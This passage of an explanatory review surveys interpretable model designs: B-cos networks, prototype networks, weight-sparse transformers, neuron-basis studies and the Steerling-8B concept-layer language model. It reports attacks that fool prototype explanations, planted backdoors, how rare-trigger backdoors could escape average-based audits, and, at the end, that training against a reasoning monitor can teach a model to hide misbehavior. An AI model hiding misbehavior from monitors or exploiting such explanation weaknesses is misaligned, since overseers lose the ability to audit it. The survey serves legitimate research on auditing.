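Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, change every layer of the network instead of adding a readable part at the end. The weighted sum that an ordinary neuron computes from its input x equals ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos θ, where ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the weight and input vectors and θ is the angle between them. With large enough weights, the neuron can respond strongly even to an input that matches them badly. A B-cos neuron fixes the length of its weight vector at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B:

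output = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|ᴮ · sign(cos θ)

A higher B shrinks the output more when the weights and the input are poorly aligned. When they point in the same direction, the output is ‖x‖ for any B. When they are 60 degrees apart, the cosine is 0.5, so the output is 0.5‖x‖ with B = 1, the ordinary linear case, and 0.25‖x‖ with B = 2.

The output can never exceed ‖x‖ and reaches it only when x and the weights align perfectly. Training rewards high scores for the correct class, and the network can produce them only if the weights in every layer align with patterns typical of that class. This means training needs no separate explanation loss. A black pixel would normally have length zero and contribute nothing, so Böhle and colleagues encode each pixel with six numbers: the three colour values and one minus each of them.

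To see why the whole network reduces to a linear map, write the formula as |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹ × (w · x). For any particular picture, the first factor is just a number. In the 60-degree example with B = 2 it is 0.5, so the neuron treats this input exactly as a linear neuron with half the weights would. A layer of such neurons is therefore a matrix for this picture, and multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix:

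output = W(x) · x

Multiplying each pixel value by its entry in W(x) gives that pixel's contribution to the score, and the contributions add up exactly to the score.

But an exact explanation is not necessarily readable. Böhle and colleagues point out that ordinary networks built with ReLU, the most common nonlinear function, also reduce to an exact linear map for each input, but people can rarely make sense of it. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to networks that work on graphs, makes the same distinction. In a B-cos network, the entries of the map show how well the weights match the input, and for images they often look like the object.

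Böhle and colleagues tested the maps on grids of nine pictures from different classes and measured how much of the positive evidence for a class fell on the right picture. The built-in maps scored close to the maximum and beat every post-hoc method they tried. On ImageNet, the conversion changed accuracy by between +0.6 and −1.9 points, and training and running the networks took up to 60% longer. Developers can now convert an existing network and fine-tune it, which takes much less compute than training from scratch. *B-cos LM* (2025) does this with language models.

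An exact map accounts for one output, but it doesn't show what would happen if the input changed. Take a neuron with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (0.5, 0.87), which again form an angle of 60 degrees. Its output is 0.25 and its map is (0.5, 0), so the first number contributes the whole 0.25 and the second contributes nothing. But setting the second number to zero doubles the output to 0.5, because the input then points in the same direction as the weights. An auditor therefore can't assume that changing an input that contributes nothing would leave the output the same. This also applies to pixels, since W(x) changes whenever the picture does.

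An exact map is not necessarily stable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises research on ReLU networks in which a tiny change to the input greatly altered the explanation but barely changed the prediction. Those attacks targeted other explanation methods, so they don't show that B-cos maps are equally fragile, but the algebra above doesn't rule it out. The map can also help someone notice that a network relies on bad evidence, though it doesn't prevent this. Böhle and colleagues found several neurons that responded mainly to watermarks, which can help a network guess the class if only some classes have them.

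### Alike to the network, alike to the eye

Unlike a B-cos explanation, which ends in pixels, a prototype explanation ends in a similarity score from an opaque encoder. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, object that two patches can be close in the encoder's internal space without looking alike to a person. They argue that "this looks like that" explains something only if the network rates the same patches as similar as the reader does, and for the same reasons. They tested ProtoPNet for cases where the network rates patches as similar but people don't, and for the reverse.

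In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues changed some of the pixels in correctly classified bird photographs by at most 8/255 of the brightness range (about 3%), which is too little for people to see. They chose the changes to lower a prototype's similarity to the part it had matched and raise it somewhere else. In one example, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received, and still named the right species. They then tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes on 200 photographs. They succeeded with at least one of the five on 99.5% of the photographs with one encoder and 93% with another, and checking only the predictions would not have revealed the attacks.

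The other experiment involved no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to all the pictures of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the pictures came from two sources, and trained ProtoPNets on them. One network classified 80% of test pictures correctly when the same species were compressed, but only 45% when no pictures were. It had evidently learned to use traces of compression to tell species apart. Its explanations showed ordinary patches of birds and didn't indicate that compression mattered.

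This resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck. The encoding of a patch can carry anything the encoder picked up there, including compression noise, but the reader sees a picture of a head and assumes that the network relied on the head. Hoffmann and colleagues note that such errors are easy to spot in images of birds but much harder in medical images, where people might hope to learn from the network what a disease looks like.

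Both problems have partial remedies. Compressing randomly chosen training pictures from every species brought accuracy to about 75% on the mixed test pictures and 76% on the uncompressed ones, and made the similarity scores less erratic. Adversarial training reduced the success rate of the attack on prototypes from 99.5% to 34% with one encoder and from 93% to 27% with the other. But it also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 75.8% to 56.3% with the first encoder and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the second.

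### Birds classified by car parts

Baniecki and Biecek took the objection further by changing the prototypes instead of the input. They trained three versions of ProtoViT on the bird photographs, each with a transformer of a different size. Then they searched a collection of car photographs for the patches whose encodings were closest to each stored bird part, replaced the original encodings with those, and readjusted the final weights. They repeated this with photographs of bird species that were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of test birds that each model classified correctly.

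| Transformer | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny (5 million weights) | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 (12 million) | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| DeiT-Small (22 million) | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |

With car prototypes, the models still classified 77.8% to 85.7% of the birds correctly. One model recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye matched a car headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Another prototype paired black wings with black car doors. Many matches seemed to depend on colour, such as blue feathers with blue paintwork. Searching for close matches improved accuracy, since a cruder version that assigned car pictures to species at random before projection reached only 69% to 77%.

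The experiment shows that a network's high accuracy is no evidence that its prototypes represent what people see in the corresponding pictures. Projection guarantees only that each prototype is the encoding of a real patch, and that encoding may not capture what people notice in the patch. A picture of a headlight can evidently stand in for a picture of an eye. People who find the original explanations convincing may therefore be reading meaning into them, a confirmation bias that Baniecki and Biecek warn about.

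The altered network does compare birds with encodings of car parts, and its scores do determine the answer, so this result does not show that the explanations misreport the computation. The original prototypes may still have been meaningful, because the encoder had learned from birds and the search chose car patches whose encodings resembled those of bird parts. If both the eye and the headlight produce an encoding for "small shiny circle", the bird prototype did pick out something real, although "eye" was too specific a name for it. A comparison with random prototypes would help show how much the car parts contribute, since a readjusted final layer may be able to classify birds from their similarities to almost any 2,000 reference points.

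To tamper with a model through this swap, an attacker would need full access to it, and an auditor who opened the list of prototypes would see cars. Prototypes from other bird species are more worrying in practice. They lower accuracy by 1.6 to 4.8 points, and few people would notice that a stored wing belongs to a species the model was never trained on.

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are at most explainable, not interpretable. They suggest concept bottleneck models for security-critical uses because nobody can swap labelled concepts in this way. Label-free bottlenecks lack the labels that this advantage depends on. The swap doesn't work on PIP-Net because it has no projection step to exploit, but Baniecki and Biecek planted backdoors in it.

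### Bringing the two kinds of similarity together

PIP-Net's paired copies were an early attempt to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to human judgment, but they cover only the alterations its developers chose. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users still often find PIP-Net prototypes with no clear meaning, and proposes adjusting the prototypes interactively to suit each user.

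Other researchers train on human judgements directly. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023) collects people's ratings of ProtoPNet's prototypes and trains a reward model to predict them. The method then adjusts the prototypes towards higher predicted ratings, replaces any whose average rating stays below a threshold, and retrains the network to fit its other parts to the new prototypes. This makes the explanations more acceptable to people but doesn't show that the network uses a patch for the reason people have in mind. If raters like a picture of a head, the reward model will predict a high rating for it even if the encoder is responding to compression noise.

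*This Looks Like That, Because… Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) deals with that problem more directly, by measuring which visual characteristics made the network treat a patch and a prototype as similar. A reader can then learn that a match depended on colour rather than shape. But this explanation is post-hoc, and the network was meant to be interpretable without one. *COMIX* (2025) combines prototypes with a B-cos encoder, whose maps trace a match back to particular pixels.

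Progress is hard to measure without asking people, so *Engram Memory Network* (2026) uses two automatic measures of how alike images look. By these measures, the prototypes its network selected were on average 17% closer to the input than those of the best earlier design, across five datasets. Both measures compare images using the internal features of another neural network, so they are imperfect substitutes for human judgement. The paper also describes a check that doesn't use these measures. It involves training the network only on broad categories, such as groups of five related classes, and seeing whether the prototypes it selects come from the input's specific class, which was hidden during training.

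*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the field, still lists the gap between the models' internal measures of similarity and human judgement as unsolved, and calls for measures that agree better with people. There may be no single human standard to match. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites psychological evidence that people's judgements of similarity depend on context and on the order of comparison, so that A can seem more like B than B seems like A. ProtoPNet's distance is the same in both directions and ignores what else is in view.

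A network could agree perfectly with people on ordinary photographs and still be vulnerable to the attack that made a network match a head to a stomach. The altered and unaltered pictures look the same to people, so training on human ratings of ordinary photographs does not teach the network how to treat the alteration. Adversarial training does, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' tests it lowered accuracy by about 20 points and still left roughly a third of the photographs open to attack.

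## Language models with most weights set to zero

Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks make a classifier's final step readable, but the network before that step remains opaque. Weight-sparse transformers are meant to make the whole computation readable. Because nearly all their weights are zero, each neuron has few connections, and in simple cases a person can trace a prediction back to the words that caused it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI and measured how much easier they are to read than ordinary dense ones.

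### Why few connections should help

Explaining a neuron's output requires knowing what each of its inputs contributes. If every neuron has 2,000 inputs, tracing an answer back through two layers means following 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million paths. With five inputs per neuron, there are 25 paths, which is few enough to draw.

Having few connections should also change what the neurons learn. A common explanation for unreadable neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many weights to write it and many more to read it back, so when weights are scarce, it is more efficient to keep each concept in one place. Gao and colleagues therefore gave their models many neurons but few connections between them.

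### How training removes the weights

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each position in the list is a channel. Two kinds of layer alternate, each reading from the channels and adding to them. An MLP layer is made of ordinary neurons and processes one token at a time. An attention layer moves information between tokens through units called heads. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token so far. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head copies to the current token.

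Gao and colleagues trained their transformers on Python code. After every training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at the start, then steadily reduces the number over the first half of training to a target, which is about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. The program still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so one of them can return if an update makes it large enough to replace a weight that was kept.

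This is a constraint rather than a penalty, because the finished model has exactly the permitted number of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the number of nonzero weights in the loss, but the resulting models predicted text slightly worse at every level of sparsity. They left one component dense, a table of which tokens tend to follow which. The table is easy to understand, and the sparse weights don't have to store the same facts.

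### Cutting out a circuit

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can still do the task.

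The search uses an on-off switch for each node, meaning each neuron, each attention channel, and each point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text, a procedure known as mean ablation. The model's weights stay fixed while a second round of training adjusts only the switches, to minimise

task loss + k × number of nodes left on

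where k sets the price of a node. The search aims for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%. The size of the circuit is then the number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

Comparing circuit sizes is fair only between models that predict text equally well, since a weaker model might have small circuits because it does less. At equal loss on the training text, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's. When Gao and colleagues removed a task's circuit and left the rest of the model in place, the model's performance on that task collapsed.

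### Closing a quotation

The circuit that closes a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its work takes two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark, single or double. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later attention layer, one head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The query at the end of the string is always the same positive number, so the head looks back to the opening mark and copies its type.

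Suppose the opening mark is one of 20 tokens, its key gives it a score of 5, and the other 19 tokens score 0. The head converts scores into shares of attention by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the mark receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 19), or about 0.89. If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 for everything else, the head writes either +0.89 at the end of the string, which favours a double closing mark, or −0.89, which favours a single one.

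Gao and colleagues checked parts of this account in the complete model. Replacing the query with a constant throughout the training text raised the loss only 18% as much as removing it. But closing strings uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the circuit's two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text. The researchers explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

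A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One channel is active at every opening bracket, a head averages that channel over all the tokens so far, and another head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. This is an unreliable way to count brackets because the average falls as the list gets longer. If two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does make this mistake, as do dense models of similar ability. They also made the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it. Reading the circuit thus exposed a weakness that would be as useful to an attacker as to an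 auditor.

The bracket circuit was harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. An auditor looking for behaviour that nobody has described would not have such examples.

### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered among zeros. On an H100, a widely used chip, the units built to multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the other units.

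Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable, which suggests that larger sparse models could be both capable and readable. Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A review a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists this limit and the cost of training as obstacles.

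In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, leogao (2025) considers it unlikely that anyone will train frontier models this way. leogao mainly hopes for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3. Such a model could help build a general theory of how these systems work. Daniel Kokotajlo replied by asking how the method would handle the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. According to the paper, capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

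### Bridges to dense models

Because dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which are simple maps before every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. One part of the loss penalizes inaccurate translation. Another part penalizes hybrid runs, which start in one model and cross a bridge to finish in the other, when their predictions differ from the dense model's original prediction.

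The researchers then found the channel that records the type of quotation mark in a small sparse model. They changed it from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

A bridged model is a post-hoc explanation, so Rudin's objection to stand-in models applies: it and the dense model may reach the same answer in different ways. The experiments partly answer this objection because they change the dense model itself, but they cover only two tasks in a four-layer model. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception.

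### Whether the circuits are real

In February 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference in size was smaller. Further tests suggested that the pruned circuits were often not what the complete model used.

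One test used a nonsense version of a pronoun task. The real task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a rule no model would have learned from stories. Pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. It had in effect built a new mechanism from the model's existing nodes.

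Individual nodes also changed their roles. One was positive on men's names in the complete model but negative on women's names in the pruned one. An attention head that attended specifically to the name in the complete model spread its attention evenly over all the tokens in the circuit. The circuit had therefore lost the step by which the complete model finds the name, but it still worked because it kept only value channels that are nearly inactive except on names.

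The most worrying result for an auditor was that pruned circuits could behave differently from the complete model on new kinds of sentence. The task was to predict the final pronoun in sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", and pruning used only examples in which the two people were of opposite sexes. A circuit can solve these by matching the pronoun to the first person's sex or by choosing the opposite of the second person's, but only the first method works when both people are the same sex. In such cases, the complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss. Many of those 77 produced circuits that gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the sexes matched, so someone who read such a circuit would have predicted the opposite of what the complete model does.

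Part of the problem may come from a step that rescales the activations before the final prediction. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so this step amplifies whatever remains, and a few nodes can have an influence they never had in the complete model. Fixing the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model but worse in another.

A commenter who works on a related method had seen similar results. The commenter explained that in a large network, a search that can choose what to delete can find deletions whose effects cancel out to produce the desired result. A better test would delete random or adversarially chosen sets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes and require the circuit to keep working each time. The commenter added that the adversarial choice needs limits, or it can break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

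Gao and colleagues had acknowledged some of this in their paper. Their circuits do not fully meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, under which an irrelevant node should be replaceable by any value it takes on real text, not just its average. They argued that mean ablation was still unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. The nonsense task is evidence against that argument, but it is not conclusive because the replication set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average. The replication's author thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name.

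The replication's author blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The bracket circuit correctly predicted errors in the complete model, which is evidence for it that doesn't depend on pruning. There is no such evidence for the 16-fold difference in circuit size, and settling that question would require repeating the comparison with a pruning method that passes stricter tests of faithfulness.

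### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid pruning. Their test, described earlier, removes only one weight at a time and looks for a short rule that describes where that weight matters. They tested OpenAI's sparse code model, the dense Pythia-70m, and a sparse and a dense model from the replication. The last two make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a training text. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose rule passed on the text it came from, on one new sample, and reliably across ten new samples.

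| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The relative advantage of the sparse models grows as the test gets stricter. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the study, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The absolute figures also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models stays the same.

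Examining a neuron's individual input weights can reveal more than examining the neuron as a whole. One neuron in the sparse story model appears to detect verbs of speech. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that some of its input weights raise its activity at words such as "said" and "whispered", while others lower it at "thought" and "believed", so the neuron separates verbs of speech from verbs of thought, which occur in similar places. Another weight, in the code model's quotation circuit, keeps the model from closing a string too early. Rules based only on the current token failed to describe this weight, but a rule that could use up to eight earlier tokens passed easily.

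At least 85% of the weights that do something had no rule that held reliably. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but their total includes the zeros. The true share of describable weights may be higher than the method found, because most of its rules only check for particular tokens and it cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person".

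### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

People who argue for sparse training assume that dense networks are tangled. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026. Cammarata's early research on an image network called InceptionV1 helped establish the assumption, but Cammarata now says it was a misreading of the evidence. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer made sense at the time. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

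For Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and about 7% have two related jobs. Many neurons seem to mix different jobs because what they detect expanded gradually during training. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

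Other researchers have reached similar results by different methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues showed that ordinary neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and traced circuits through them directly. In an Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds both to John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and to the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Part 2* (2026), they report that such neurons also help an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned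 models.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. A second model, given a written description of a neuron, could distinguish passages that activate that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

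A prediction can be hard to understand even when each neuron behind it is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear description, auditing one prediction from the largest Gemma 3 model would mean checking hundreds of thousands of them, which only software could do.

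These findings are compatible with those of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, who found almost no describable weights in dense models. A neuron may respond to a clear concept even though it computes that response from thousands of small weights that make no sense individually. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also studied tiny dense models, while Cammarata's evidence comes mostly from much larger ones. If ordinary neurons are as clear as the 2026 studies suggest, there is little reason to use 100 to 1,000 times as much compute on sparse training just to learn what the neurons represent.

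Sparse training still guarantees that, on any input, a zero weight carries nothing directly from one neuron to another. By contrast, the result of Tigges and colleagues is an average over ordinary text, so a backdoor whose trigger almost never occurs would barely affect it, even if the backdoor worked through the activations they removed. But so far, only models far smaller and weaker than those most people use have this guarantee.

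## Language models that write through a concept layer

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI models, makes only the last step of a language model readable, but its model has 8 billion weights. The company's *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced it in February as the first model that can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to its training data. Before the model scores the possible tokens, it represents its internal state as a mixture of concepts such as "tenant-landlord legal relations". Each token's score is the sum of the concepts' contributions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a technical report the company first published in June, explains the design.

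Smaller language models had concept layers before Steerling-8B, but they used far fewer concepts than its roughly 135,000. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applies the bottleneck design to language models. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applies it to a model that works on sequences of amino acids, to make the model easier to control and debug.

### What reaches the output layer

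Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in tokens that the training program has masked. It writes one block of 64 tokens at a time and can fill the positions within a block in any order. For each position, a transformer produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model's output layer would turn h directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Madsen and colleagues put a concept module in between:

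1. Two small networks read h and give every concept an activation between 0 and 1. Of the concepts, 33,732 had labels before training began, and the model discovers the other 101,196 itself.
2. Each concept has its own vector, as long as h. The module multiplies the vectors by their activations and adds them up, which gives a labelled part L and a discovered part D.
3. The module computes the remainder, R = h − L − D.
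4. The output layer receives L + D + R and multiplies it by fixed weights to get the scores.

The remainder, R, bypasses the concepts. Since R is whatever L and D leave out of h, L + D + R always equals h. The concept module therefore divides h into named and unnamed parts without limiting what reaches the finished model's output layer, which receives exactly what it would have received without the module. If the module had given a concept an activation of 0.1 instead of 0.9, R would have made up the difference and the model would have written the same text.

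*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version whose module passes on only L + D, without the remainder. The company later compared the two versions in a smaller model. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, levelled off at about 31% without the remainder and 36% with it. The team therefore kept the remainder, but applies random deletions to it during training so that the model learns not to depend on it.

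### One token's score

Suppose the model is continuing a text about a rental deposit, and "tenant" is a candidate for the next gap. The numbers below are invented. "Match" measures how strongly a concept promotes "tenant", and is the product of the concept's vector with the output weights for that token.

| Part of the sum | Activation | Match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant-landlord law (labelled) | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
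| Second-person address (labelled) | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| A discovered concept | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Remainder | | | 0.7 |
| Score for "tenant" | | | 5.0 |

Someone who wants the model to write less about tenancy law can change that concept's value from 0.9 to zero, which lowers the score to 1.4. This works only if the program keeps the remainder at its old value, because recomputing it would add the 3.6 back to the score.

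The sum is exact, but it would be exact even if the concept vectors were random, because the remainder would absorb any mismatch. Its exactness is therefore no evidence that an activation of 0.9 matches its label. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges that leakage is possible here too, for example if an activation labelled "sports" also encodes gender.

As in image classifiers with a concept bottleneck, the network that produces the activations remains opaque. Guide Labs also offers traces from the output to the prompt and to the training data. The trace to the prompt is an estimate from gradients. The trace to the training data finds passages similar to the output, but Madsen and colleagues say it doesn't establish what caused the output.

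### Labelling a trillion tokens

No existing list of concepts covered the range of text that a language model learns from, so Guide Labs built one with a system called Atlas. Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each, and a language model, Mistral Small, wrote short tags for every chunk. Atlas then grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, used Mistral Small to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Nearly all the labels are topics, with a few for tone, demographic references and matters relevant to alignment. A smaller network was then trained to assign these labels and applied them to the whole training text, about 11 billion chunks.

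These labels are noisy. On a scale where 1 means that a concept is absent from a chunk and 3 that it is moderately present, Mistral Small gave the smaller network's labels an average of 2.94. In another test, people saw only the words unusually common in a concept's chunks. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and that they did not in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the Atlas names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other participants 3.50. The names thus seem to suit the text they came from, but these ratings don't test whether the model's activations follow the names.

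Discovered concepts have no labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them after training, from the tokens their vectors promote most, so the names are post-hoc explanations. Some of the concepts are easy to recognise, such as British spelling, "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. On a measure of coherence computed from the model's vectors, discovered concepts mostly score between 0.20 and 0.30 and labelled ones between 0.35 and 0.45.

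### Four losses

Steerling-8B learns its words and its concepts together, by minimising the sum of four losses:

- The language loss measures how badly the model predicts the masked tokens.
- The concept loss measures how far the activations of the labelled concepts depart from the Atlas labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the vectors of the correct labels. This pushes the remainder towards zero.
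- The independence loss grows with the covariance between L and D, which discourages the discovered concepts from repeating what the labelled ones already express.

An Atlas label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token. The concept loss therefore combines the activations of all the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that at least one of them expresses the concept. If three tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the combined probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

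To limit leakage, the training program often replaces the predicted activations with the correct labels before they reach the output layer. It does this every time at first, later about half the time, and never by the end of training. Training on the language loss can't add extra information to a value that gets overwritten. In a smaller trial, phasing out the replacement early left the language model's predictions as good as before, but the concept vectors fit their labels much less well. A language model rated the fit about 2.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.7 when the replacement lasted longer.

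### What the concepts cost, and whether scale makes them cleaner

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens and compared it with six open models of similar size that had used between 2 and 16 times as much compute. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, above LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but below the other four, which scored between 60.0 and 67.3. Its score is about 11% below the average of the six. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it answers 46% of questions correctly, while the four stronger models answer 64–66%.

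This comparison can't isolate the concept module's effect on performance, because the models also differ in their data and training. Better evidence comes from pairs of small models that differ only in whether they have the module. Madsen and colleagues found that both kinds improve with compute at similar rates, and they describe the module's reduction in performance as a small, fixed offset. But the largest of the small concept models used only about 30 times as much compute as the smallest, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much as the largest of these small models.

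The team also reports that concepts become cleaner with scale. Four measures all improved with compute in the small models, and the team fitted curves to them to predict the values for Steerling-8B.

| Measure | Better when | Predicted | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Share of scores from concepts | higher | 0.919 | 0.876 |
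| Fit of vectors to labels (1–5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The predictions are fairly good, but the measures are weaker evidence about meaning than their names suggest. The first two are training losses, so they should improve with more training. But the independence loss rose sharply in the last third of Steerling-8B's main training run, which the team attributes to its training schedules.

The share of scores from concepts includes both labelled and discovered concepts. In the invented example it would be (3.4 + 0.9) / 5.0, or 86%, although the labelled concepts supply only 68%. The share also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative, so it doesn't show when they cancel out. If the discovered concept contributed −2.4 instead of 0.9, the share would rise to 89%, but the remainder's 0.7 would make up 41% of the final score of 1.7.

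How well the vectors fit their labels is the most informative of the four measures, because no loss in the main run trains it directly. However, the judge was Mistral Small, which had also named the concepts. An earlier set of measures gave a more modest result when Ismail and colleagues compared three model sizes. Larger models were better at separating the labelled part from the rest, but no better at detecting concepts.

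### Learning to look readable

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model appear interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The general concern is well founded, because training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to hide misbehavior without stopping it. This concern applies to some parts of Steerling-8B's design more than others.

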